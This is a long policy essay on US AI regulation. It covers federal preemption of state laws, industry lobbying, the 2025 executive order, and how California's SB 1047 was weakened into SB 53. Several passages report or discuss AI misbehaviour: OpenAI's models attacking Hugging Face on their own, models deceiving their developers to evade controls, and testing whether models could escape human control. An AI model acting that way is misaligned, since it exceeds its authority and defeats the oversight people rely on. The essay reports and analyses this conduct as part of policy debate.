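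The preemption trade could distribute its burdens in a similar way. Rules that make an AI catastrophe less likely would benefit nearly everyone a little, but the state laws that Congress displaced in return might protect particular people, such as job applicants rejected by hiring software or teenagers who confide in chatbots. These people would give up a specific protection for a benefit everyone shares, and few of the negotiators who made the concession would be among them. How much they would lose depends on how broad the preemption is. Ball's bill, for instance, would block new state laws on algorithmic discrimination only where they targeted developers.

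In June 2026, more than 130 organisations, including the service workers' union SEIU, argued in a letter to congressional leaders that only the states were enforcing any protection against harm from AI (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). They also denied that state laws formed a conflicting patchwork, saying that states had passed few regulatory laws and had deliberately kept them alike. In *Congress shouldn't block Massachusetts from protecting workers from AI*, a writer in CommonWealth Beacon made the workers' case to Trahan and asked her for a national minimum that states could exceed.

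Leicht's plan for private talks strengthens the objection. People outside the room would see the terms only after the negotiators had settled them, and could then do little but accept or oppose them. Their representatives would still vote, but much of a law's content is decided before any vote. An expert at a European think tank told researchers studying industry influence that the stage before a proposal exists is potentially the most important.

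### How companies influence AI policy

Private talks also favour whoever has the most lobbyists and technical knowledge. Critics fear this will lead to regulatory capture, where rules are bent to serve the firms they regulate. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more strictly, as industry influence that results in policy against the public interest. Successful lobbying for a good law would therefore not count.

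The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five people in academia or research, and ten from civil society organisations, four of them European. They asked which of 15 mechanisms of influence mattered most in AI policy.

| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
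| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and standards and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials directly, for instance at private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers whom policymakers listen to | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their systems or release them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Trade on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
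| Donations and gifts | Fund campaigns or give things to officials | 4 |

The other nine are the revolving door between government and industry, procedural obstruction, private threats, flooding officials with information, shared group identity, personal networks, public relations, influence over the media, and influence over private regulators such as auditors. Two interviewees independently gave Cédric O as an example of the revolving door. He is a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the European Union's AI Act that would have covered Mistral.

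Agenda-setting is the hardest of these to police in a negotiation, because it works through what people take for granted. Some interviewees worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were becoming the template for regulation. Something similar could happen in the preemption trade, where most of the disclosure on offer resembles what frontier developers already publish. That alone would not prove capture, since a company's existing practice may also be a sensible rule.

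The study has clear limits, many of which the researchers state. They did not choose interviewees at random and contacted nobody then working for a company that builds general-purpose models. Before asking which mechanisms mattered, they showed each interviewee a list, which may have prompted some answers. The counts show how many interviews a mechanism came up in, not how well it works. Most interviewees did not believe American AI policy was captured at the time.

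The study offers less evidence against preemption than critics of preemption might hope. Wei and colleagues list weak federal policy that displaces state policy as one possible outcome of capture, but they take that from earlier research on capture in general. None of their interviewees thought AI companies were then pursuing capture by changing who governs. Just over a year later, technology companies were lobbying hard for the moratorium, so the interviews may have taken place too early to reflect this.

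Capture is also a reason to distrust any regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who regulate in haste will rely on dominant technology companies for expertise they lack. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts the common view that big firms seek rules to keep rivals out, because technology companies have seldom lobbied for such rules. It expects a central regulator to face pressure from many other interests, including lawyers, health care and the media. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared weak rules or no rules, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

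Lobbyists already work in state capitals, so refusing a federal deal would not remove them. A federal agency might resist them better in one respect. Bullock points out that under Illinois's new frontier law, AI companies will pay their own auditors, and he expects this to reward the auditors who cause the least trouble. Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complex auditing scheme for companies in other states. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of lenient ones, if its leadership took the job seriously. The risk of capture is therefore a stronger reason to write a deal carefully than to refuse one.

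### A wider coalition

One answer to the exclusion problem is an agenda that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms could pursue together. Arnold and Toner proposed such an agenda two years before the Trahan draft. They suggested, for example, that at least some of the AI systems federal agencies buy should have to be certified by an outside auditor. A public board could then supervise the auditors, as one already supervises the firms that audit listed companies. Arnold and Toner also called for more expertise in government, which is close to the first remedy for capture that Wei and colleagues propose.

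The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 brought many of these people together, mainly to block proposals. The alliance opposed the June draft even though it offered federal testing capacity, outside audits and incident reports, a good part of what Arnold and Toner had recommended. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups. A union and a safety group may both want an audit rule, but that doesn't make up for the union's loss of state laws on AI at work. A coalition that broad could support a federal bill without preemption, or perhaps one with preemption narrow enough to preserve the state laws its members care about.

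People who want to pause advanced AI development have a separate reason to refuse. A disclosure rule requires a company to describe a system's dangers but still lets the company build it. Audits may add little, because Bullock finds it unclear what would happen under the June draft to a developer that hired an auditor, opened its records and then ignored the advice. Someone who thinks the next generation of models could escape human control would see no reason to give up state powers in exchange for disclosure and audits. They would probably refuse even the narrow exchange Bullock favours, since the federal rules would still allow the development they want to stop.

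## The capability-first case for a light national rule

The safety groups that rejected the June 2026 draft were relying on the states to keep passing laws. The capability-first camp wants Congress to halt much of that lawmaking and replace it with one light national rule. Some of the camp's arguments are for making the rule national and others are for keeping it light, so a safety advocate could agree that the rule should be national and still want it to be strict.

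### What differing state laws cost

Andreessen Horowitz has made the fullest case against a patchwork of state laws. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) imagines a messaging company that must offer one version of its app in Florida and another in California. He expects differing state rules on AI models to slow development in the same way. A large platform may have hundreds of lawyers and can assign engineers to work on a new state law, but a start-up may have no full-time lawyer, so it has to take engineers off its product. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gives the same reason, describing 50 regulatory regimes that are especially hard on start-ups.

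Neither Perault nor the order estimates the cost, which depends largely on whether the laws conflict or only overlap. If one safety document satisfies several states, a company writes it once and each further state adds little. If one state forbids what another requires, the company needs separate products, as in Perault's example. Andy Jung of TechFreedom said in May that "certainly the laws are different", according to Broadband Breakfast. The 130 organisations that wrote to Congress in June said states had deliberately kept their laws alike. The two sides may have different laws in mind. Bills on frontier safety resemble one another, even in their deadlines for reporting incidents.

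The camp's most useful witness is Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, because he criticised his own state's law. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* quotes his warning that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination would "create a complex compliance regime" for everyone who develops or deploys AI. Polis asked Congress to preempt such laws. But the burden he described comes from a single complicated law and would exist even if the other 49 states did nothing.

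Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, also points out that Congress has displaced state rules in aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety. These precedents show that preemption is normal for national markets. They don't support a light rule, though, because Congress gave federal agencies considerable power over aircraft and medicines.

A different complaint is that the strictest states end up regulating everyone. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* objects to rules set by the most onerous states, primarily California and New York. But if companies follow California's rules everywhere, they face something closer to one rulebook than to 50, which lowers the cost of dealing with different state laws. The remaining objection is about self-government, since people in Texas cannot vote for California's legislators,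 and a federal floor would not resolve it.

### Early rules and established firms

a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* warns that compliance costs entrench the companies that can afford them. It quotes Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official: "paperwork favors the powerful." The firm invests in start-ups and so has a financial interest in this argument, but large companies plainly can spread a fixed legal cost over more revenue.

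The capability-first camp would regulate what people do with AI and leave development mostly alone. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* argues that laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade already reach many harms, and that prosecutors may need technical training more than new statutes. a16z's roadmap adds that new laws should deal only with marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what existed before. Developers of the more powerful base models would disclose who built a model, when they released it, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, its languages and its terms of service. Unlike SB 53, the roadmap wouldn't require them to explain how they test for dangerous capabilities. However, a16z suggests that a federal office test whether models could help with biological or nuclear attacks or evade human control. Safety advocates want such tests too, along with a power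 to act on the results, which the roadmap doesn't mention.

Safety-first lawmakers have partly answered the point about small firms by setting thresholds. California's SB 53 places its main duties only on large companies, so the argument applies much better to Colorado's law. A start-up could still pay indirectly if its supplier raised prices, but that is a weaker objection than a16z's.

The case for waiting until the harms are clearer has held up less well. Casado (2024) made it for a16z in *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*, when hundreds of AI bills were circulating in the states. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without any customer misusing them, so a rule covering only customers' use would not have applied. Existing law might punish such a break-in afterwards, but it would not require a developer to monitor its models during testing. Leicht had already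 argued in the spring that delay would hurt the capability-first camp itself. He expected more harmful incidents if no minimal rules restrained the least careful companies, and he thought each incident would turn the public further against AI.

### Open models and competition with China

An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Start-ups can build on such a model without depending on a large laboratory. The roadmap also treats openness as a reason for national rules, since people in every state can download a model as soon as it is published. It is more tentative about the size of the benefits, and lists the role of open-source tools in competition and security among the subjects that publicly funded research should cover.

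Safety advocates worry about the same ease of copying. A government can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Leicht estimates that widely available systems usually trail the frontier by nine months. If that holds, a government that finds a dangerous capability in a closed model has less than a year to prepare before open models may have it too.

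Perault begins his argument about China with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose release in early 2025 alarmed American policymakers. He notes that Texas and California did not set policy for the space race. He argues that if American companies spend their resources complying with state law, users will get their AI from other countries, perhaps including China. Trump's order also describes a race with adversaries for supremacy.

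DeepSeek's release is good evidence that American developers have a serious competitor, but it does little to show that state regulation held them back, because it came before California had enacted SB 53 and before Colorado's law was due to take effect. The argument also needs an estimate of how much a rule would delay developers. Publishing a safety document would probably shorten a frontier developer's lead very little, while a long wait for a government licence could shorten it a lot. Another answer to the argument is to protect the lead through export controls on chips, as Anthropic prefers.

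### The order of December 2025

A president cannot repeal state laws, but the order directed several federal agencies to work against them. Trump told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It could argue that a law interferes with interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the most onerous state laws. States with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money, a penalty similar to the one in the moratorium the Senate had struck out five months earlier. Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.

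The Federal Communications Commission was also instructed to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission was instructed to explain when federal law against deception preempts state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

The order names topics on which state laws should survive, including child safety, data centre infrastructure and a state government's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the bill that the president's advisers were to draft for Congress, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

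In the earlier example with invented figures, the capability-first camp's fallback is worth 3 and preemption alone is worth 8. Executive action could raise the value of the fallback, because lawsuits and grant conditions might remove the state laws. If the camp puts the chance of this at *q*, its fallback is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 8*q*, or 3 + 5*q*. The preemption trade is worth 5, so a camp confident enough in the courts to put *q* above 0.4 should refuse it.

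By spring there was little reason for such confidence. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but in May the National Law Review described the Commerce list and the steps at both commissions as stalled. The delay to the list mattered most, because the broadband penalty applies to states whose laws are on it and the communications commission's deadline is counted from the date the list is published.

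The government did join one case, a suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed in April to block Colorado's law before it took effect on 30 June. The Justice Department intervened on 24 April. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI’s fight against Colorado’s AI bias law* (2026) calls this the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law. Colorado's law was the only state law Trump's order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that the court paused enforcement.

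That pause is weak evidence of how frontier safety laws would fare in court. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the Justice Department claimed that Colorado's law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling discrimination by race, sex and religion. That claim would hardly work against a statute on catastrophic risk. A challenge to SB 53 would more likely rest on free speech, since the order also directs Commerce to look for laws that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. Each challenge needs its own suit, and Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that the government must meet a demanding standard to win even a temporary block. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, speaking on the same panel as Jung, said that authority over preemption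 "ultimately lies" with Congress.

### The framework of March 2026

On 20 March, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a four-page list of recommendations for Congress. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development. They could not penalise a developer when someone else used its model to break the law, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. States would keep their general laws against fraud and consumer harm, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI.

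The framework seems to protect state child-safety laws less broadly than the order does. It would preserve "generally applicable" laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A state law written specifically for companion chatbots might not qualify.

In exchange for preemption, the White House offered something to several groups outside the safety-first camp. Parents would get controls over their children's accounts, and platforms likely to attract minors would have to reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation. Performers might get federal protection against digital copies of their voices, and households would not pay higher electricity bills because of data centres. On frontier risk, the framework calls only for national security agencies to understand what the models can do and to plan for those capabilities, in consultation with developers. It would create no new federal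 body to write AI rules. For the safety-first camp, this is close to preemption with nothing in return. Leicht doubts that moderate politicians would turn to such a document after a major incident, because its main selling point was stopping the patchwork of state laws.

### How Leading the Future is meant to work

The electoral effort began with talks between Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI, according to a Wikipedia profile carried in The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*. The super PAC that followed launched with more than $100 million committed. Its two leaders are Josh Vlasto, who once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, who runs a Republican consulting firm. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes separate affiliates for candidates of each party and a nonprofit,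 Build American AI, that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) reports that the group says its main goal is to elect candidates from both parties who support federal AI policy over a state-by-state approach. In its launch statement, reprinted by Albany CEO, the group promised scorecards on legislators and said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the people who support them. It planned its first campaigns in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The first three states have since enacted frontier safety laws.

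Its model is Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*. Fairshake meant its spending in those races to influence legislators it never attacked. A member of Congress who watches a colleague lose has to consider whether sponsoring a similar bill is worth the risk of becoming the next target.

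Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fund can afford to attack ten members and that 100 are thinking of sponsoring an AI bill. Each faces a one-in-ten chance of attack. If 80 drop the idea, the remaining 20 each face a one-in-two chance, and more will probably give up. Each withdrawal gives the others more reason to fear an attack, so the fund may never have to spend most of its money. The process can also reverse, since the risk to each sponsor falls as more come forward.

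Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks Leading the Future was trying to "intimidate" lawmakers out of acting on AI safety at all, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Leicht similarly describes the aim as a "climate of fear", but considers Alex Bores a bad first target. The threat works only if other politicians are sure that the money caused the defeat. Rival spending in Bores's favour made the cause less clear and suggested that fighting the industry can attract donations. His eventual defeat still left the threat with some force, but how much is hard to measure because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too nervous to introduce.

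### The split of 2026

OpenAI sided with a16z on the moratorium, but by September 2026 it had joined Anthropic in calling for mandatory national rules. Leicht had noticed OpenAI's tone changing in the spring, when it published a blueprint for preparing society for rapid AI progress. He thought the document might be meant only to calm worried employees and politicians. OpenAI's later request for a stricter SB 53 is evidence against this, although by then the company had to answer for the Hugging Face attack.

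Trump remained opposed to regulation. Riccardi, in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*, reported in November that Democrats saw his position as a gift and that some Republicans had moved away from it, most notably Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. DeSantis had already defended state laws before the midterms, telling a university audience that "we have a right to do this", according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. Nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter by a South Carolina Republican also defending state laws.

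The administration did not always follow Trump's position in practice. In May 2026, the National Law Review noted reports that it was considering government clearance for certain frontier models before release, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the review of new drugs. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Developers thus faced possible strict control without a statute to limit it, which gives even a company that dislikes regulation a reason to want one.

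OpenAI's change of position brings the largest laboratories closer to a deal, since a mandatory national rule can still displace state laws, but it does not bring the president closer. If Trump vetoed a bill that the laboratories and the safety groups both supported, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

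## Does compromise weaken state safety laws or get them passed?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of frontier AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill that mostly requires developers to publish the precautions they have chosen. The same Democratic state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both bills, and largely the same companies lobbied over them. A bill of intermediate strength might also have passed, so the sequence alone does not show that all the weakening was necessary.

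### How SB 1047 changed in 2024

Wiener's first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it would have a hazardous capability. Examples included making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers that could exclude this had to certify their reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. Others could still train the model, but only if they had strong security, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely, and if no unreasonable risk remained.

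The bill let a developer give the certificate if it expected its model to perform worse than one already known to be safe. Frontier companies could rarely have said that, so most would have needed the second route. The mention of perjury probably also contributed to the claim that developers could go to jail when other people misused their products. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls that claim misleading.

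LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions of the bill between March and August. Some amendments added duties. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed requiring outside audits from 2028, which the first text had not required, and the final text moved the start date up to 2026. The August amendments mostly reduced duties. According to an encyclopedia article on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Wiener changed it substantially on 15 August in response to industry advice and removed the Frontier Model Division.

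The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both chambers passed no longer required a certificate of safety. It instead required developers to take "reasonable care", the standard courts already apply in negligence cases. The bill now covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and some expensive adaptations of them. The state could fine a developer only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The legislature also removed a rule requiring developers to publish uniform prices.

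Much of the original bill remained. Developers would still have to be able to shut a model down, and they could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An independent auditor would check their compliance every year. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community and safety experts, would approve updates to the compute thresholds.

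### One qualified supporter and a veto

The August changes narrowly won over one frontier developer. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs but said it was not certain.

Other companies were less satisfied. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had written to Wiener with concerns, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. Meta had earlier told lawmakers that the bill would endanger open models and "rely on standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked for a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), which called the requirements premature. A letter posted by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024)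 said the amendments added flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems".

Concessions also carried a risk on the safety-first side, where some supporters thought there was little left to concede. Even before the August amendments, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They pointed out that it did not require a licence or government permission before training.

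Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reprints his veto message at length. In it, he accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

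A concession to smaller developers had made the bill more vulnerable to Newsom's criticism that it missed cheaper models. The first text had no minimum cost and covered any model with abilities similar to those of the largest. Wiener gave up that broader coverage when he accepted a $100 million threshold, but Newsom still vetoed the bill.

### SB 53 and its late amendments

After the veto, Newsom appointed an expert group, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, partly on its report. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, presents it as a way to turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law and stresses that it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

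This time Anthropic supported the bill without its earlier hedging. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company favoured disclosure over the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It said the bill would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed, so competition would not tempt them to drop those practices later.

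The committee listed a broad range of supporters, including the state's labour federation, the union SEIU California, Common Sense Media, the University of California and a few small AI companies such as Elicit. Anthropic was the only frontier developer listed on either side. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further.

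The other large developers, whose names are missing, were not necessarily neutral. Transformer reported that companies were now complaining mostly in Wiener's office instead of in public. OpenAI's Chris Lehane did write to Newsom on 11 August 2025, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

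SB 53 partly meets this request. The state may accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The European code does not count as a substitute, and a federal agreement would not excuse a developer from publishing its safety framework. No document shows whether Lehane's letter prompted the clause.

The largest cuts came on 5 September, about a week before the final vote. The committee had already approved a stronger version by 10 votes to none. Its analysis says Wiener had since narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and records these changes among others:

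- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The revenue at which a developer takes on the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they use internally, and would send the state confidential summaries instead.
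- The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology would advise the legislature on this instead.

The business groups thanked Wiener for the improvements and asked for further changes. They considered a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted 60 days to correct any violation before a penalty applied. They also objected to the revenue threshold, because a small company can build a dangerous model. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, so their formal opposition may understate what the amendments achieved.

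The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. In the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation", so Newsom's office had helped shape the text before the bill reached him.

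### The three texts compared

The table sets the two versions of SB 1047 beside SB 53 as signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations or with similar abilities | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train, and of some costly adaptations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
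| **Liability before harm** | Fines for any violation | Fines only if the violation also poses an imminent threat; court orders possible in other cases | Fines for large developers that fail to publish or report, make false statements or break their own framework |
| **Audits** | No yearly outside audit; a state office could accredit outside certifiers | Yearly outside audit from 2026 | None; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
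| **Ability to shut down** | Needed unless the developer has certified the model as safe | Needed before training starts | No such duty |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees who report violations | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on critical risks, who report violations or unreasonable risks | Employees who work on safety risks and report violations or serious dangers |
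| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour; 30% for later violations | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The difference between the penalties in SB 1047 and SB 53 grows with the size of the model. For a model that needed $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047 as passed would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company it can fine.

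But SB 53 is easier to violate. SB 1047's large fines would have required actual harm or an imminent threat, whereas California can now fine a large developer for a missing document. A small fine that the state can impose early may influence routine conduct more than a huge one that must wait until a disaster has happened or is imminent. That depends on whether the attorney general sues over missing paperwork.

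SB 53 also covers some things that SB 1047 did not address as directly. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Any frontier developer must report a model that deceives it to evade its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Wiener's office calls the deception rule a world first.

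The biggest weakness of SB 53 may be that it sets no minimum standard for the precautions in a developer's framework. The state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a company that promises less has less to violate. The company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under SB 1047, a developer with a vague protocol would still have owed a duty of reasonable care.

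### Why the law became weaker

SB 53 may differ from SB 1047 because Wiener made concessions to companies, feared a second veto, or came to believe that disclosure works better. These explanations overlap, but each fits some changes better than others.

A change of view explains SB 53's basic design fairly well. The expert report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 contains all three. Transformer notes that the report did not seriously discuss legal liability. A legislator persuaded by the report could have dropped SB 1047's shutdown duty and its penalties tied to harm without any pressure from industry. Anthropic also said it supported SB 53 after considering the lessons of SB 1047.

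The same explanation does not fit the amendments of 5 September. They removed audits even though the experts had emphasised independent evaluation, and they raised the revenue threshold fivefold even though the experts had warned against thresholds based on company size. The committee's analysis contains no sign that new evidence against audits had emerged in the meantime.

Governor Newsom's published reasons do not explain those cuts either. He had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet he signed SB 53, which kept the same compute threshold and put its main duties on the developers with the most revenue. He had also written that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable", which gives no reason to cut the maximum fine by 90 percent. He may have given other reasons in private.

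The most direct evidence suggests that the September cuts came from bargaining with companies, because the committee says Wiener narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators seem to have needed little persuading. The stronger version had passed the committee unanimously, and the final bill got eight more votes than a majority of the 40-member Senate. A unanimous committee vote does not guarantee a majority on the floor, but Wiener seems to have made the cuts mainly to satisfy people outside the legislature.

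Bargaining and the veto probably worked together. Companies have no vote in Sacramento, but Newsom had already vetoed one bill and might listen to them again. A second veto would have left Wiener with another year without a law, so the safety-first side could gain from accepting demands it thought unjustified.

Whether it had to accept all of them is less clear. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bill's sponsors valued a law with audits at 4, a law without audits at 3, and no law at 0. Dean Ball told Transformer in early September that SB 53 had about a 75 percent chance of becoming law that month. If that was the chance without audits, the weaker bill was worth 0.75 × 3, or 2.25. Keeping the audits would have been better if the chance of a signature stayed above 2.25 ÷ 4, or about 56 percent. Nobody outside the talks knows whether an audit requirement that started only in 2030 would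 have lowered the chance below that.

Private records could help separate the explanations. If Newsom's staff asked to remove the audits before any company did, that would point to the governor. If the new wording came from the letter that business groups sent on 12 July, that would point to the companies. A memo in which Wiener's staff or the sponsors doubted that auditors could do the job would suggest that they had changed their minds. Public sources so far include the letters and successive versions of the bill, but not the conversations in between.

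### New York, Illinois and later California laws

Other states could treat SB 53 as a ceiling and stop at its level, or they and California could build on it. New York provides some evidence for both. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. According to the California committee, the version passed in June required incident reports within 72 hours and protected contractors as well as employees who reported dangers. Its penalties reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, it did not require a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model.

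Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes with the bill's sponsors. Their December 2025 agreement kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but it cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. A first violation in New York would therefore cost no more than in California, which had already enacted its law.

Hochul got these changes without vetoing the bill, which strengthens the case that a governor's power affects a bill's text even when the governor signs it. But this doesn't separate the effect of that power from the effect of lobbying, because companies could appeal to Hochul as they had to Newsom. A better test would be a state whose governor had promised in advance to sign any frontier bill, because fear of a veto could not explain any deep cuts the legislature made there.

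Illinois is evidence that a concession in one state does not firmly limit what the safety-first camp can win in others. California removed a requirement for yearly audits from SB 53, but Illinois included one in its frontier AI law, SB 315, although the companies will pay the auditors.

California also returned to outside checks in 2026 with AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 began as a proposal to register AI auditors with the state, and SB 813 as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify AI systems. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies may one day require additional legislation. Starting in 2027, the Department of Technology must also advise every year on which developers the law should cover. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature must pass each one and the governor must sign it.

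### What SB 53 has changed so far

There is little public evidence of SB 53's effects, partly because the law was designed to require what leading developers were already doing. A published framework shows that a company complied, but the company might have published it without the law. Better evidence would come from a developer that had never published a framework before the law, or from one that had planned to stop publishing but continued. Comparing frameworks from before and after the law could also show whether companies have made their promises vaguer now that the state can fine them for breaking those promises.

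Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must report each year on disclosures by employees. Both reports will combine the cases and remove names. They may show that developers are reporting incidents, but they probably won't show which companies changed their behaviour.

The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an earlier indication of what was lost through the late amendments. SB 1047 as passed would have required developers to report a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of their controls, if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI would arguably have had to tell the attorney general about the attack within 72 hours.

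Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The rule on deception might have covered the attack, but only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a much greater danger. An intrusion with no such deception and no casualties could therefore fall outside the law, even though incident reports are meant to provide this kind of warning.

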